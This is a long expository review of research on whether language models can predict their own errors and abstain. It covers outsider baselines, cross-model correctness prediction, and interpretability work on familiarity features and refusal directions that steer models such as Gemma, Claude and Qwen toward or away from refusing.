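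An outsider can predict some of a model's errors from the domain of the question. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a predictor can do well by recognizing history questions and predicting errors on them. It will wrongly predict errors on questions about Abraham Lincoln if the model knows a lot about Lincoln but little other history. On ParaRel, the set of short factual questions that Zhang and colleagues used to test R-Tuning, Llama 3 8B's accuracy was close to 0% or 100% in many domains, so in those domains a predictor could do well from the domain alone.

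A predictor can also use the form of the question as a shortcut. On Mintaka, a set of trivia-style questions, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 73% of yes-or-no questions, 55% of questions asking for a person, place or thing, and 40% of questions asking for a number. A guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so a predictor can forecast success on these questions without any information about what the model knows.

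Incomplete answer keys give a predictor a less obvious shortcut. For the ParaRel question about Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, the only accepted answer is "physics", so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. If this happens often, a predictor can learn that answers to questions about someone's field of work tend to be marked wrong, which reflects gaps in the answer key rather than in the model's knowledge.

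Seo and colleagues make a related criticism of SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions researchers have used to test abstention training. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) created it in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* to measure self-knowledge. They checked whether a model's response resembled any of a set of uncertain sentences, and scored how well this identified the unanswerable questions. But a question such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" is labelled "unanswerable" whether the respondent is a small model, a large model or an expert on mountains, so the task is one of reading comprehension.

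SelfAware's scoring also takes credit away from a model that expresses uncertainty about an answerable question, even if the model doesn't know the answer. The knowledge-weighted model from *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* would score badly because it flagged answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones. Yet on the answerable questions, it flagged wrong answers about three times as often as right ones, which is better evidence of self-knowledge than a high SelfAware score would be.

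### How far the question alone can go

Researchers can't list every shortcut, so Seo and colleagues estimate their total effect. Their outsider is sBERT, a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its general meaning. It is large enough to tell a history question from a science question but too small to store many facts. A small neural network then learns to predict from these numbers whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. A second network with the same design learns to predict this from Llama's own activations, taken just before it answers. Seo and colleagues call the outsider's score the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE:

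AQE = A(φ′(s′))

model-side contribution ≈ A(φ(s)) − AQE

Here, s is Llama's activations, and φ is the network that takes them as input. Similarly, s′ is the encoder's output, and φ′ is the network that takes that output as input. A is a measure of success. When A is AUROC, Seo and colleagues multiply it by 100, so random guessing scores 50.

On ParaRel, the outsider, which had never had access to Llama, scored 82.61, about six points below the probe on Llama's own activations (88.76). On the other five datasets, the outsider scored between 67 and 70. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) used a much cruder cue, only how often a question's wording occurred in a model's training data, and found a weaker result, an AUROC of about 0.6 on general factual questions.

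Seo and colleagues then trained both predictors on 15 of ParaRel's domains and tested them on the other 16. The outsider fell to 57.55, only a little better than guessing, and the probe fell to 70.34. Most of their earlier success had come from seeing in training which domains Llama was good at. The new domains may contain equally useful cues, but neither predictor had been able to learn how those cues related to Llama's errors.

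This bears on R-Tuning because Zhang and colleagues used the same data, divided in the same way. In the trained domains, their models' selectivity of 65 to 67 points corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.83, and the sentence encoder did equally well. In the new domains, their selectivity of 36 to 46 points corresponds to 0.68 to 0.73, compared with 0.58 for the encoder. The comparison is loose, since the two studies tested different models and a yes-or-no decision usually has a lower AUROC than the graded score behind it. Still, R-Tuning's results in the trained domains are little evidence that the models had learned anything about their own knowledge. The results in the new domains are somewhat stronger evidence, because the models did better than the encoder there.

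A simpler signal from Llama was more robust than the probe. Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens (words or parts of words). On ParaRel, this confidence score had an AUROC of 69.23 in the original test and 73.12 in the new domains, slightly above the probe. On Mintaka, it also overtook the probe when the test domains were new and the yes-or-no and number questions were removed. They argue that a single number has little room to encode a question's domain, so it must mostly reflect the model's state. That is plausible, but the model may also be less confident whenever a subject is unfamiliar.

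### Can one AUROC be subtracted from another?

On ParaRel, the gap between the probe and the outsider grew from 6.15 points in the original test to 12.79 in the new domains. Seo and colleagues take such increases as a sign that predictors use more model-side information once shortcuts are gone. This interpretation depends on their assumption that the contributions of the two kinds of information add up to the total.

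The assumption can't be literally true of AUROC. If model-side information alone scored 6.15, it would rank nearly every pair of questions in the wrong order, and reversing its ranking would give an excellent predictor with a score of 93.85. Subtracting 50, the score for guessing, from every score would fix this and leave the differences unchanged.

The more serious problem is that a point of AUROC is harder to gain when the score is already high. In the original test, the outsider scored 17.39 points below a perfect 100, and the probe closed 35% of that gap. In the new domains, the outsider scored 42.45 points below 100, and the probe closed 30% of the gap. By this measure, Llama's activations contributed slightly less in the new domains.

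A simple model shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose that two independent signals each follow a normal distribution, with the same spread for right and wrong answers. Let d be the distance between the averages for right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and d² (both signals) = d² (question-side) + d² (model-side)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A model-side signal with an AUROC of 70 by itself would raise the outsider's 82.61 to about 85.9, a gain of 3 points. The same signal would raise 57.55 to about 71.2, a gain of 14. The growth from 6 to 13 points could therefore occur with no increase in the use of model-side information. On these assumptions, the actual results imply that the model-side signal was worth about 78 by itself in the original test and 69 in the new domains. Real signals are unlikely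 to be independent or normal, so these values are only illustrative, but they show that subtraction can get the direction of the change wrong.

The same calculation of shares for Seo and colleagues' other datasets gives no consistent pattern.

| Test of Llama 3 8B | Outsider | Probe on own activations | Difference | Share of remaining points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 82.61 | 88.76 | 6.15 | 35% |
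| ParaRel, new domains | 57.55 | 70.34 | 12.79 | 30% |
| Mintaka, original | 66.67 | 77.09 | 10.42 | 31% |
| Mintaka, new domains, no yes-or-no or number questions | 61.62 | 72.79 | 11.17 | 29% |
| HotpotQA, original | 70.14 | 80.58 | 10.44 | 35% |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 55.37 | 73.17 | 17.80 | 40% |
| Explain, original | 69.40 | 84.68 | 15.28 | 50% |
| Explain, new domains | 61.89 | 68.55 | 6.66 | 17% |

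HotpotQA has questions that require combining facts, and Explain asks for a longer explanation of a named subject. Seo and colleagues also give 68.37 for the outsider on the original HotpotQA, which would make the share 39%. The share fell on three datasets and rose on one. With Llama 3 70B, the share rose on ParaRel from 28% to 33%.

The probe beat the outsider in every row, so Llama's activations contain useful information that the encoder's numbers lack. But the encoder is a weak outsider because it may not distinguish a world-famous singer from an obscure one, while almost any large language model would. The difference in scores may therefore reflect general knowledge about which questions are hard as well as information about Llama. The subtraction can also understate the contribution of the model's state, because it attributes any information that the state and the question share entirely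 to the question.

### Using another language model as the outsider

A stronger outsider is another large language model. In an early test of this kind, reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. To find out whether these estimates captured self-knowledge or just the difficulty of the question, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training data.

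On TriviaQA, model A correctly answered 650 test questions that model B got wrong, and model B correctly answered 826 that model A got wrong. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only B got right. Model B's average was 48% on the questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only A got right. The estimates therefore contained some information specific to each model, but not much.

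Kadavath and colleagues also trained each model to predict the other's successes. After training, models A and B predicted A's successes equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. Model B predicted its own successes better than model A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 compared with 0.846. The researchers called these results "mixed but encouraging".

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, found that Mistral 7B predicted the correctness of LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B did. Classifiers built on general-purpose sentence encoders also did about as well as probes on the models' own activations, although fine-tuning a whole language model did much better than either.

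One possible explanation is that a predictor learns which kinds of questions a model tends to get wrong, without assessing its answers. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with a friend, Alice, who speaks many languages imperfectly. Someone with a spreadsheet of her error rates could recognize which language she is speaking and predict how likely she is to make a mistake, without understanding a word. To test how well this approach would work, they replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original right and wrong labels, so the predictor could learn only which questions tended to be answered incorrectly. It did about as well as a probe but much worse than a predictor trained on the real answers.

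The predictors in the Mistral comparison could see the answer they were judging. Mistral may therefore have done better because it could answer more of the questions correctly, in which case it was checking LLaMA-2's answers rather than predicting its errors. A model deciding whether to abstain often sees only the question.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama 3 70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on the exam questions in MMLU. Each training run used about 10,000 examples, and each test about 3,500. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, with an AUROC of 0.875 against 0.788. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. They then removed the answers, so the predictor had to predict in advance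 whether the model would answer correctly.

Without the answers, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. This is the study's most prominent evidence against self-knowledge, but accuracy is a poor measure here. Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would be about as accurate as either model. AUROC is more informative because always giving the same prediction scores 0.5.

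| Model whose success is predicted | Predicted by Qwen2.5-72B | Predicted by Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.753 | 0.747 |

Qwen was the better predictor of both models. The two self-predictions average 0.755, and the two cross-predictions average 0.743. Each model appears once as predictor and once as target in each average, which removes the effect of Qwen's general strength, so the difference of about 0.01 estimates the advantage of predicting oneself. The same calculation gives 0.013 for Kadavath and colleagues' two models. For two further pairs that Xiao and colleagues tested without answers, it gives 0.009 (Qwen2.5-7B with Llama 3.1 8B) and 0.005 (Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3-8B).

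All four estimates are positive, but differences this small could be noise. When five models predicted themselves and one another without fine-tuning, self-prediction averaged 0.685 and cross-prediction 0.694. If models have private information about their errors, its effect in these comparisons is small at most.

Xiao and colleagues then trained a single Qwen3-8B predictor on the records of eight models. When shown the answers, it outperformed predictors trained separately on each model's record, with an average AUROC of 0.866 against 0.825 on MMLU. It also worked on Phi-3-mini, whose record was not in its training data. With the error rate limited to 5%, Llama 3 70B could answer 30 percentage points more of the questions using the predictor's forecasts than using its own untrained confidence. An outside system can thus decide well when a model should decline to answer, without the model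 taking part in the decision.

A similar result holds for models' stated confidence. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) asked many models whether they would get a question right and averaged their replies. On five of six benchmarks, this average predicted a given model's success better than that model's own confidence did, even though the researchers sampled the model's own judgment 20 times. The two were nearly equal on the sixth. The models' stated confidence seems to have mostly reflected a shared judgment of how hard the question was.

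### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that tests like these can hide private knowledge. They studied Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. An outsider can therefore use signs of its own success to predict the other model's.

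Suppose that two models, A and B, each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both are right on 500 and both are wrong on 300, and each alone is right on another 100. Suppose also that a predictor has perfect information about whether B will succeed on each question but none about A. If it uses B's success to predict A's, it identifies 300 of A's 400 errors and wrongly predicts errors on 100 of A's 600 correct answers, which gives it an AUROC of 0.79. Model A could have equally good private knowledge of itself, and a comparison of imperfect predictors might still show little difference between the predictors.

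Self-knowledge can only help to predict behavior that differs between models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how well models predict their own behavior in general, expresses this as

self-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between one model's behavior and the average of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. With r = 0.8 and c = 1, at most 36% of the variation would be specific to the model. This is an upper limit because a model may have stable peculiarities that it cannot report.

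Ashuach and colleagues isolate what differs between models by testing on disagreement subsets, the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. This extends the comparison that Kadavath and colleagues made with models A and B. Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict a target model's correctness from its own activations and from those of other models, including an encoder with 8 billion parameters. They took the activations at the end of the question, before any answer. They trained the probes on all kinds of questions and restricted only the test to disagreements. A probe trained only on disagreements could have learned simply to predict the opposite of the outside model's success.

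On the full test sets, two of the three models had no advantage in predicting their own correctness. Gemma had an advantage on factual questions, but its activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so it may just have represented the questions better. On the disagreement subsets, every model's own activations predicted its factual correctness better than any outside activations did, and the advantage was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. If better representations of the questions were the only cause, the model with the best representations would also be the best predictor of the other models, so this pattern is good evidence of model-specific information.

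Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage at about 5%. This is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score, calculated as

(own − best outside) / (1 − best outside)

where both scores are AUROCs. In absolute terms the advantage is smaller. In a version of the test that added the larger Qwen3-32B as another outside source, the advantage, averaged over layers (the successive stages of a model's processing), was between 0.015 and 0.034 for the original three models. Two of the nine differences, both on Mintaka, were no longer statistically significant. The published figures imply that the models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. The best layers did somewhat better, with advantages of up to 0.08. Even where private knowledge should matter most, the models' activations barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

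The choice of questions also puts outsiders at a disadvantage. In the example with models A and B, the predictor based only on B has an AUROC of 0.79 on all the questions but 0 on the 200 disagreements, where B's success always means A's failure. A real outside probe will have the same problem to some degree. Ashuach and colleagues argued that greater difficulty wouldn't explain why outside probes lost more on the disagreements, because it should hurt both kinds of probe equally. That answers the objection about difficulty, but the outside probes would also lose more if part of their signal predicted the wrong outcome on these questions. The advantage still shows that model-specific information exists, but its size on these selected questions doesn't show how much that information would help a model to abstain on ordinary ones.

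In mathematics, the models had no consistent advantage even on disagreements. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the difference stayed near zero at every layer. For GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems, outside probes usually did better, though each comparison rested on only 142 to 216 questions. In factual recall, the advantage was absent in the early layers, appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the model and then grew. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the model is retrieving facts from memory at this point, and that retrieval would depend on what the model had learned, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on its structure. This could also help explain why Xiao and colleagues found so little on MMLU, which mixes recall with reasoning.

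Another way to remove shared difficulty is to compare only questions that the same number of other models solved. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) does this with four models and nine benchmarks. An estimate based on a model's own past successes and failures still predicted its correctness better than chance in 35 of 36 cases. Models therefore have individual strengths and weaknesses that shared difficulty doesn't explain. But anyone with a record of those successes and failures could make the same estimate, so information specific to a model doesn't have to come from inside it.

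### Private knowledge or familiarity?

The advantage in factual recall might come from a model's internal estimate of whether its answer will be right, but it could also come from how familiar the entity in the question is. Suppose Gemma's training data included many articles about a certain singer and Llama's included few. The name would be more familiar to Gemma, and Gemma would also be more likely to give the singer's birthplace correctly. Gemma's activations would then be a better predictor of Gemma's accuracy than Llama's activations, even if Gemma's recorded only how familiar the singer was.

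Another experiment by Ashuach and colleagues makes this explanation more plausible. They reduced each question to a list of its names and nouns, preceded by "This text discusses", and trained probes on the model's activations for this text to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly. These probes retained 54% of the original probes' performance above chance on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA, so much of the signal depended on which things the question mentioned.

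These percentages probably overstate the role of the subject's name, because the remaining nouns can also reveal what the question asks, as "landlord" would in a question about Marie Curie's first landlord. They also describe the full test sets, not the disagreements, so they don't show how much of the private advantage comes from familiarity. Running the same experiment on the disagreement subsets would help measure that. Even a signal about the particular fact may not show whether the model's answer is correct, since other researchers have found that internal states reflect whether a model recalls something more than whether what it recalls is correct.

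A little evidence suggests that models' stated confidence reflects what they know as well as how famous the subject is. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared models' confidence ratings with the subject's fame and with whether the model had earlier answered the question correctly. Models typically rated their confidence 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among obscure subjects, confidence was unrelated to differences in fame (a correlation of −0.005) but slightly higher for facts the models had known (0.134), which accounts for about 2% of the variation in confidence. Claude's confidence correlated about equally with fame (0.38) and knowledge (0.39), while GPT-4o's correlated more with fame (0.31) than with knowledge (0.21).

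However, a subject's fame may not match a model's familiarity with it, because an obscure subject can appear often in the training data. The model would then be more confident about that subject and more often right. The weak correlation with knowledge could therefore still reflect familiarity, unless it is measured by comparing different facts about the same subject.

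## Does recognising a name control refusal inside the model?

Probes can find a lot of information in a model's activations, but some of it may have no effect on whether the model refuses. To test whether refusals depend on familiarity, researchers change the activations while the model is running and check whether it refuses more or less often.

### Features and steering

At each layer, a model's activations form a vector, a list of numbers that rarely have a clear meaning individually. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

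x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the model's vector, each d is a direction in the dictionary, each a is the strength of that direction, and b is a constant. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero. Researchers call these directions features, and many respond to something recognizable, such as a topic or a sentiment.

Steering means adding a multiple of one direction to the vector:

x_new = x + αd

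The number α sets the strength and sign of the push. If adding one direction makes refusals more common, but adding others of the same size does not, then that direction can cause refusal.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for familiarity features in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. These were base models, trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The researchers took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database, and asked the models for facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. The researchers dropped the cases in between.

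They then gave each feature a separation score:

s = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

To find features that detect unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. They wanted features that worked for every type of entity, so they ranked features by their lowest score across the four types. They also excluded features that responded to more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top "known" feature responded to LeBron James, and the top "unknown" feature responded to a made-up player, Wilson Brown, and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

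These features can't represent whether the model knows a particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues chose them by their activity at the last token of the name, and in their prompts the name came before the fact requested. A language model processes text from left to right, so at that token it had no information about which fact the prompt would request.

To check whether the features were responding to unusual strings of letters instead of unfamiliar entities, Ferrando and colleagues compared the features' activity on ordinary web text with how predictable each token was, and found almost no correlation. They also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models were trained. The unknown feature responded to 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, while the known feature responded to 6%, 22% and 13%. The unknown feature missed many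 songs that the models could not have known, though some of the titles may have appeared in the training data with other meanings.

### Steering a chat model

To test refusal, Ferrando and colleagues switched to the chat version of Gemma 2, which Google had trained partly on examples that encourage refusals. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. When they added the unknown feature to the 2B model, it refused almost all of them, whatever the type of entity. Adding the feature also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. To check that the effect was specific to the unknown feature, they compared these results with the average for ten randomly chosen features, added at the same layer and strength.

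Adding the known feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could make the model hallucinate. For example, the model declined a question about Wilson Brown without steering but made up an answer when the feature was added.

Ferrando and colleagues also changed the model's weights so that no part of the model could write along the unknown direction, and refusals fell sharply. Unlike adding the feature, this shows what happens when the model lacks a signal it normally uses.

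The pushes were large, at about twice the length of the model's own activation vector, and a strong push can do more than make a name seem unfamiliar. Asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin, although it had no knowledge of him. At moderate strengths it said it lacked access to the information. At a higher strength it described him as a professional soccer player, and at the highest it produced partly garbled text.

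Gemma 2 9B showed a similar pattern with smaller effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the unknown feature increased refusals, but adding the known feature did not reduce them.

The study's most informative finding may be that the features came from the base model. Chat training seems to have connected refusal to a familiarity signal the model already had. This fits the mechanism Kang and colleagues proposed, in which training teaches a default response to unfamiliar questions. A model that already represents familiarity would need to learn very little to use it for refusal.

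Familiarity also affected recall. Attention heads move information between positions in a text, and when a model retrieves a fact, some of them copy details from the name to the place where the answer will appear. These heads attended more to known names. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the known feature increased attention to the name significantly more than each of ten random features did, and adding the unknown feature reduced it significantly more than nine of the ten did. In Gemma 2 9B, the top unknown feature reduced it significantly more than only one of ten random features did. A steered model may therefore refuse partly because steering has stopped it from retrieving the fact, in which case its refusal would still depend on a failure of recall.

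### Refusal as the default

Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) summarizes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers at the company traced how features activate and suppress one another while the model answers a single question. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model did not know the name, and these features led it to decline. When they asked about Michael Jordan instead, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Claude answered "Basketball".

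Interventions supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, Claude named a sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features on the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes gave an uncertain reply such as "Underspecified".

A hallucination that occurred without steering is a clearer test of what the features detect. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude chose "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, Claude refused. It had declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, without any steering. So a feature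 labelled "known answer" can respond to a familiar name when the model doesn't have the answer, which is how an associated hallucination could get past a model's refusal training.

This is good evidence for a mechanism, but it comes from a handful of prompts, and the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, which fits the mechanism less well. In Gemma 2 2B, activating the unknown feature could make the model refuse questions about famous players. Something else about Jordan or the question was enough to keep Claude answering.

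### Familiarity by degrees

Names a model clearly knows differ in many ways from names it clearly doesn't, so a harder test is whether familiarity also explains which names the model refuses to answer about within each group. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested this on Google's Gemma-4-12B with 42 well-known Polish athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The prompt asked in Polish who each person was. Brzezinka measured familiarity by how concentrated the model's activations were at a middle layer. Brzezinka chose that layer only for how well it separated well-known from invented names, so the choice was not tuned to predict refusals.

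Gemma refused seven of the well-known athletes, mostly those with lower familiarity scores. The AUROC was 0.955 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.00).

Among the obscure and invented names, familiarity hardly predicted refusals, with an AUROC of about 0.6 and confidence intervals that included 0.5. The model's late layers distinguished refused names from answered ones, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. But a late layer may only reflect a decision the model has already made, so this result doesn't show what led to it.

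Brzezinka then steered the model along a familiarity direction, the difference between its average activations for well-known athletes and for the other two groups. Each row below covers 42 athletes.

| Athletes | Refused without steering | Refused after a push toward "familiar" | Refused after a push toward "unfamiliar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure | 81% | 0% | not reported |
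| Invented | 64% | 0% | not reported |

The 24% is ten athletes, three more than in the ranking test. When Brzezinka pushed unfamiliar names toward "familiar", the model made up fluent biographies for them. Sampling five answers to each question, instead of always taking the most likely next token, gave nearly the same results.

These pushes were smaller than those in Gemma 2. Brzezinka scaled them by the length of the activation vector divided by the square root of its 3,840 dimensions. The push that made the model refuse every well-known athlete was about 39% of the vector's length, and the push that eliminated refusals was about 13%. However, Brzezinka applied them at every position while the model wrote its answer, not only where it read the name.

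Random directions of the same size never produced a refusal, but at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, they reduced every output to nonsense, so the model couldn't have written a refusal. The control shows that steering in an arbitrary direction doesn't cause refusal, but it leaves open whether another meaningful direction would work as well. Brzezinka acknowledges this, and also that the familiarity direction came from the same athletes used to test it.

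Refusal also depended on the type of subject. On a larger set of real people and places, Gemma refused between 52% and 64% of questions about athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of questions about cities, although both the people and the cities ranged from famous to obscure. If refusal depended only on familiarity, Gemma would probably have declined many more questions about obscure cities. Brzezinka attributes the difference between people and cities to special caution about biographies.

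Some models have a clear familiarity signal but almost never refuse. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), Brzezinka studied four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 billion to 11 billion parameters. The same kind of activation measure separated well-known names from invented ones (AUROC 0.95 to 1.00) and well-known athletes from obscure real ones (AUROC 0.97 to 1.00). Yet across 2,520 answers about athletes, the models refused twice and hedged once. Familiarity alone does not produce refusal in these models, so some part of training has to connect the two.

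The Bielik results also show that a model can recognise a name without being able to answer questions about the person. The smallest model separated famous from invented athletes almost as well as the largest. But under a strict standard that required five correct answers out of five, the smallest got none of the 42 famous athletes right, and the largest got 19. Under a more lenient standard that ignored harmless omissions and cut-off answers, the smallest got 6 and the largest 33. If training tied the smallest model's refusals only to familiarity, the model would still answer questions about famous athletes and get most of them wrong.

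### How much of ordinary refusal comes from familiarity?

These experiments show that a familiarity signal can cause refusal, at least in some models. They give weaker evidence about how much the signal contributes without steering, because steering can move it well beyond its normal range.

Suppose a model gives every question a refusal score and declines if the score is above zero:

score = 2 − f − 3r

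Here f is the subject's familiarity, which normally lies between 0 and 1, and r is 1 if the model has retrieved the fact and 0 if it hasn't. The score is at most −1 when r is 1, so the model answers, and at least 1 when r is 0, so it declines. Abstention therefore depends only on recall, however familiar the subject is.

Suppose a researcher lowers f by 2.5. The score is then at least 0.5 even when the model has retrieved the fact, so the model declines every question. Raising f by 2.5 instead brings the score to −0.5 or lower even when the model has retrieved nothing, so it answers every question. Steering f therefore moves the refusal rate to 100% or to zero, even though this model's ordinary refusals do not depend on familiarity.

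Real models are unlikely to be this simple, and there is evidence that familiarity affects their refusals even without steering. Removing the unknown direction from Gemma 2 reduced its refusals, whereas setting f to zero in the example would change nothing. Familiarity also helped predict which well-known athletes Gemma-4 refused, and Claude made its mistake about Karpathy without steering. But the two Gemma-4 results for unfamiliar names fit the pattern in the example. Familiarity barely predicted which of those names the model refused, even though steering could stop it from refusing any of them.

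Estimating how much familiarity normally contributes to refusal would require smaller, more local changes to the familiarity signal. Brzezinka suggests changing the signal only at the end of the question, before the answer begins, and testing on new names. Researchers could also measure how much of the effect of changing a name on refusal passes through the signal. Another experiment could hold the signal fixed and change whether the model retrieves the fact. If refusals still changed, they would depend on more than whether the model recognises the name.

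Ferrando and colleagues found a possible source for such a contribution in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B. Using only questions that the model had answered, they searched for features that differed between right and wrong answers. The best feature distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responded to statements that something was unknown or undisclosed. Unlike the familiarity features, it was measured after the whole question, when the model had read both the name and what was being asked about it. The result shows that the feature predicts errors, but not that it affects refusals. Some of its predictive power could also come from familiarity.

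### Refusal directions that are not specific to knowledge

Steering may act partly on a general tendency to refuse. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* looks for directions using pairs of prompts that differ in only one part. One pair asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote a made-up novel called *Starlight Reverie*. The average difference in activations over 64 such pairs gives a "model knowledge" direction. The paper also computes similar directions for ambiguous questions and for harmful requests.

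They tested the directions on 128 new pairs of each type, mainly with Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Adding the knowledge direction in the middle layers made the model decline more questions about fictional things, and subtracting it made the model decline fewer. Random directions had no effect. But adding the knowledge direction also made the model decline more questions about real things, so it increased caution as well as sensitivity to missing knowledge. Because the pairs contrast real names with fictional ones, the direction could equally represent unfamiliarity or the absence of an answer.

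Each direction also affected the other's type of refusal. Before steering, the model expressed uncertainty about who played Susie Trenton, a fictional character, in the film *When We First Met*. After the researchers subtracted the harm direction, which weakened the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, it named a nonexistent actress, Emily Lacey. The knowledge and harm directions had a cosine similarity of 0.19. This is low, but the similarity between two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions would typically differ from zero by only about 0.02.

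Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a much larger overlap. They built 213 sets of four similar prompts. For example, one prompt in a set might ask for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, another might make a sensitive request about a real person, and the other two might be similar questions the model should answer. They tested three standard chat models and versions of them with additional refusal training, including the CRaFT method of Zhu and colleagues. The directions for knowledge and safety refusals had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where the two directions were most similar.

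The difference from 0.19 probably reflects the prompts as well as the models. Son and colleagues matched their knowledge prompts to safety prompts on topics such as personal data and cybersecurity, so some of the knowledge refusals may also have involved caution about a sensitive topic. They also kept only the sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended, and reported the similarity at its highest point. The figure is strong evidence of a shared component in these refusals, but the similarity may be lower for ordinary questions about birthplaces or film directors.

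A probe trained to identify safety refusals also identified knowledge refusals, with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that the safety probe captured more of what the two types of refusal have in common. The knowledge probe may have learned to detect fictional or unsupported subjects, which would have helped little with harmful requests about real subjects. In later layers, the two types of refusal became easier to tell apart, and the part specific to knowledge refusals was related to uncertainty. Son and colleagues propose that a model first selects refusal and then selects the reason for it.

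*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) shows that a refusal signal can depend on something other than an unfamiliar name. The study used 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and events after the models' knowledge cutoff, the date when their training data ends. Qwen3-1.7B gave the following responses.

| Questions | Right | Wrong | Refused |
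|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff (296) | 140 | 156 | 0 |
| After the cutoff (488) | 95 | 246 | 147 |

The model got about two-thirds of the obscure questions from before the cutoff wrong and refused none of them. It refused only questions about later events, and nearly all of those named a year. Kazei concludes that the cutoff cue, rather than uncertainty about the fact, triggers refusal. A recent year can't be the whole explanation, because the model still answered 70% of the later questions. But if its refusals tracked errors, it would probably have refused some of the earlier questions it got wrong.

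Kazei also tested whether a model's activations predict refusals better than the text does. The task was to distinguish the questions a model refused from those it answered wrongly. Probes of the activations were more accurate than the best of four predictors that used only information about the question, by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage was within the noise on these questions but 18 to 25 points on two other sets of factual questions.

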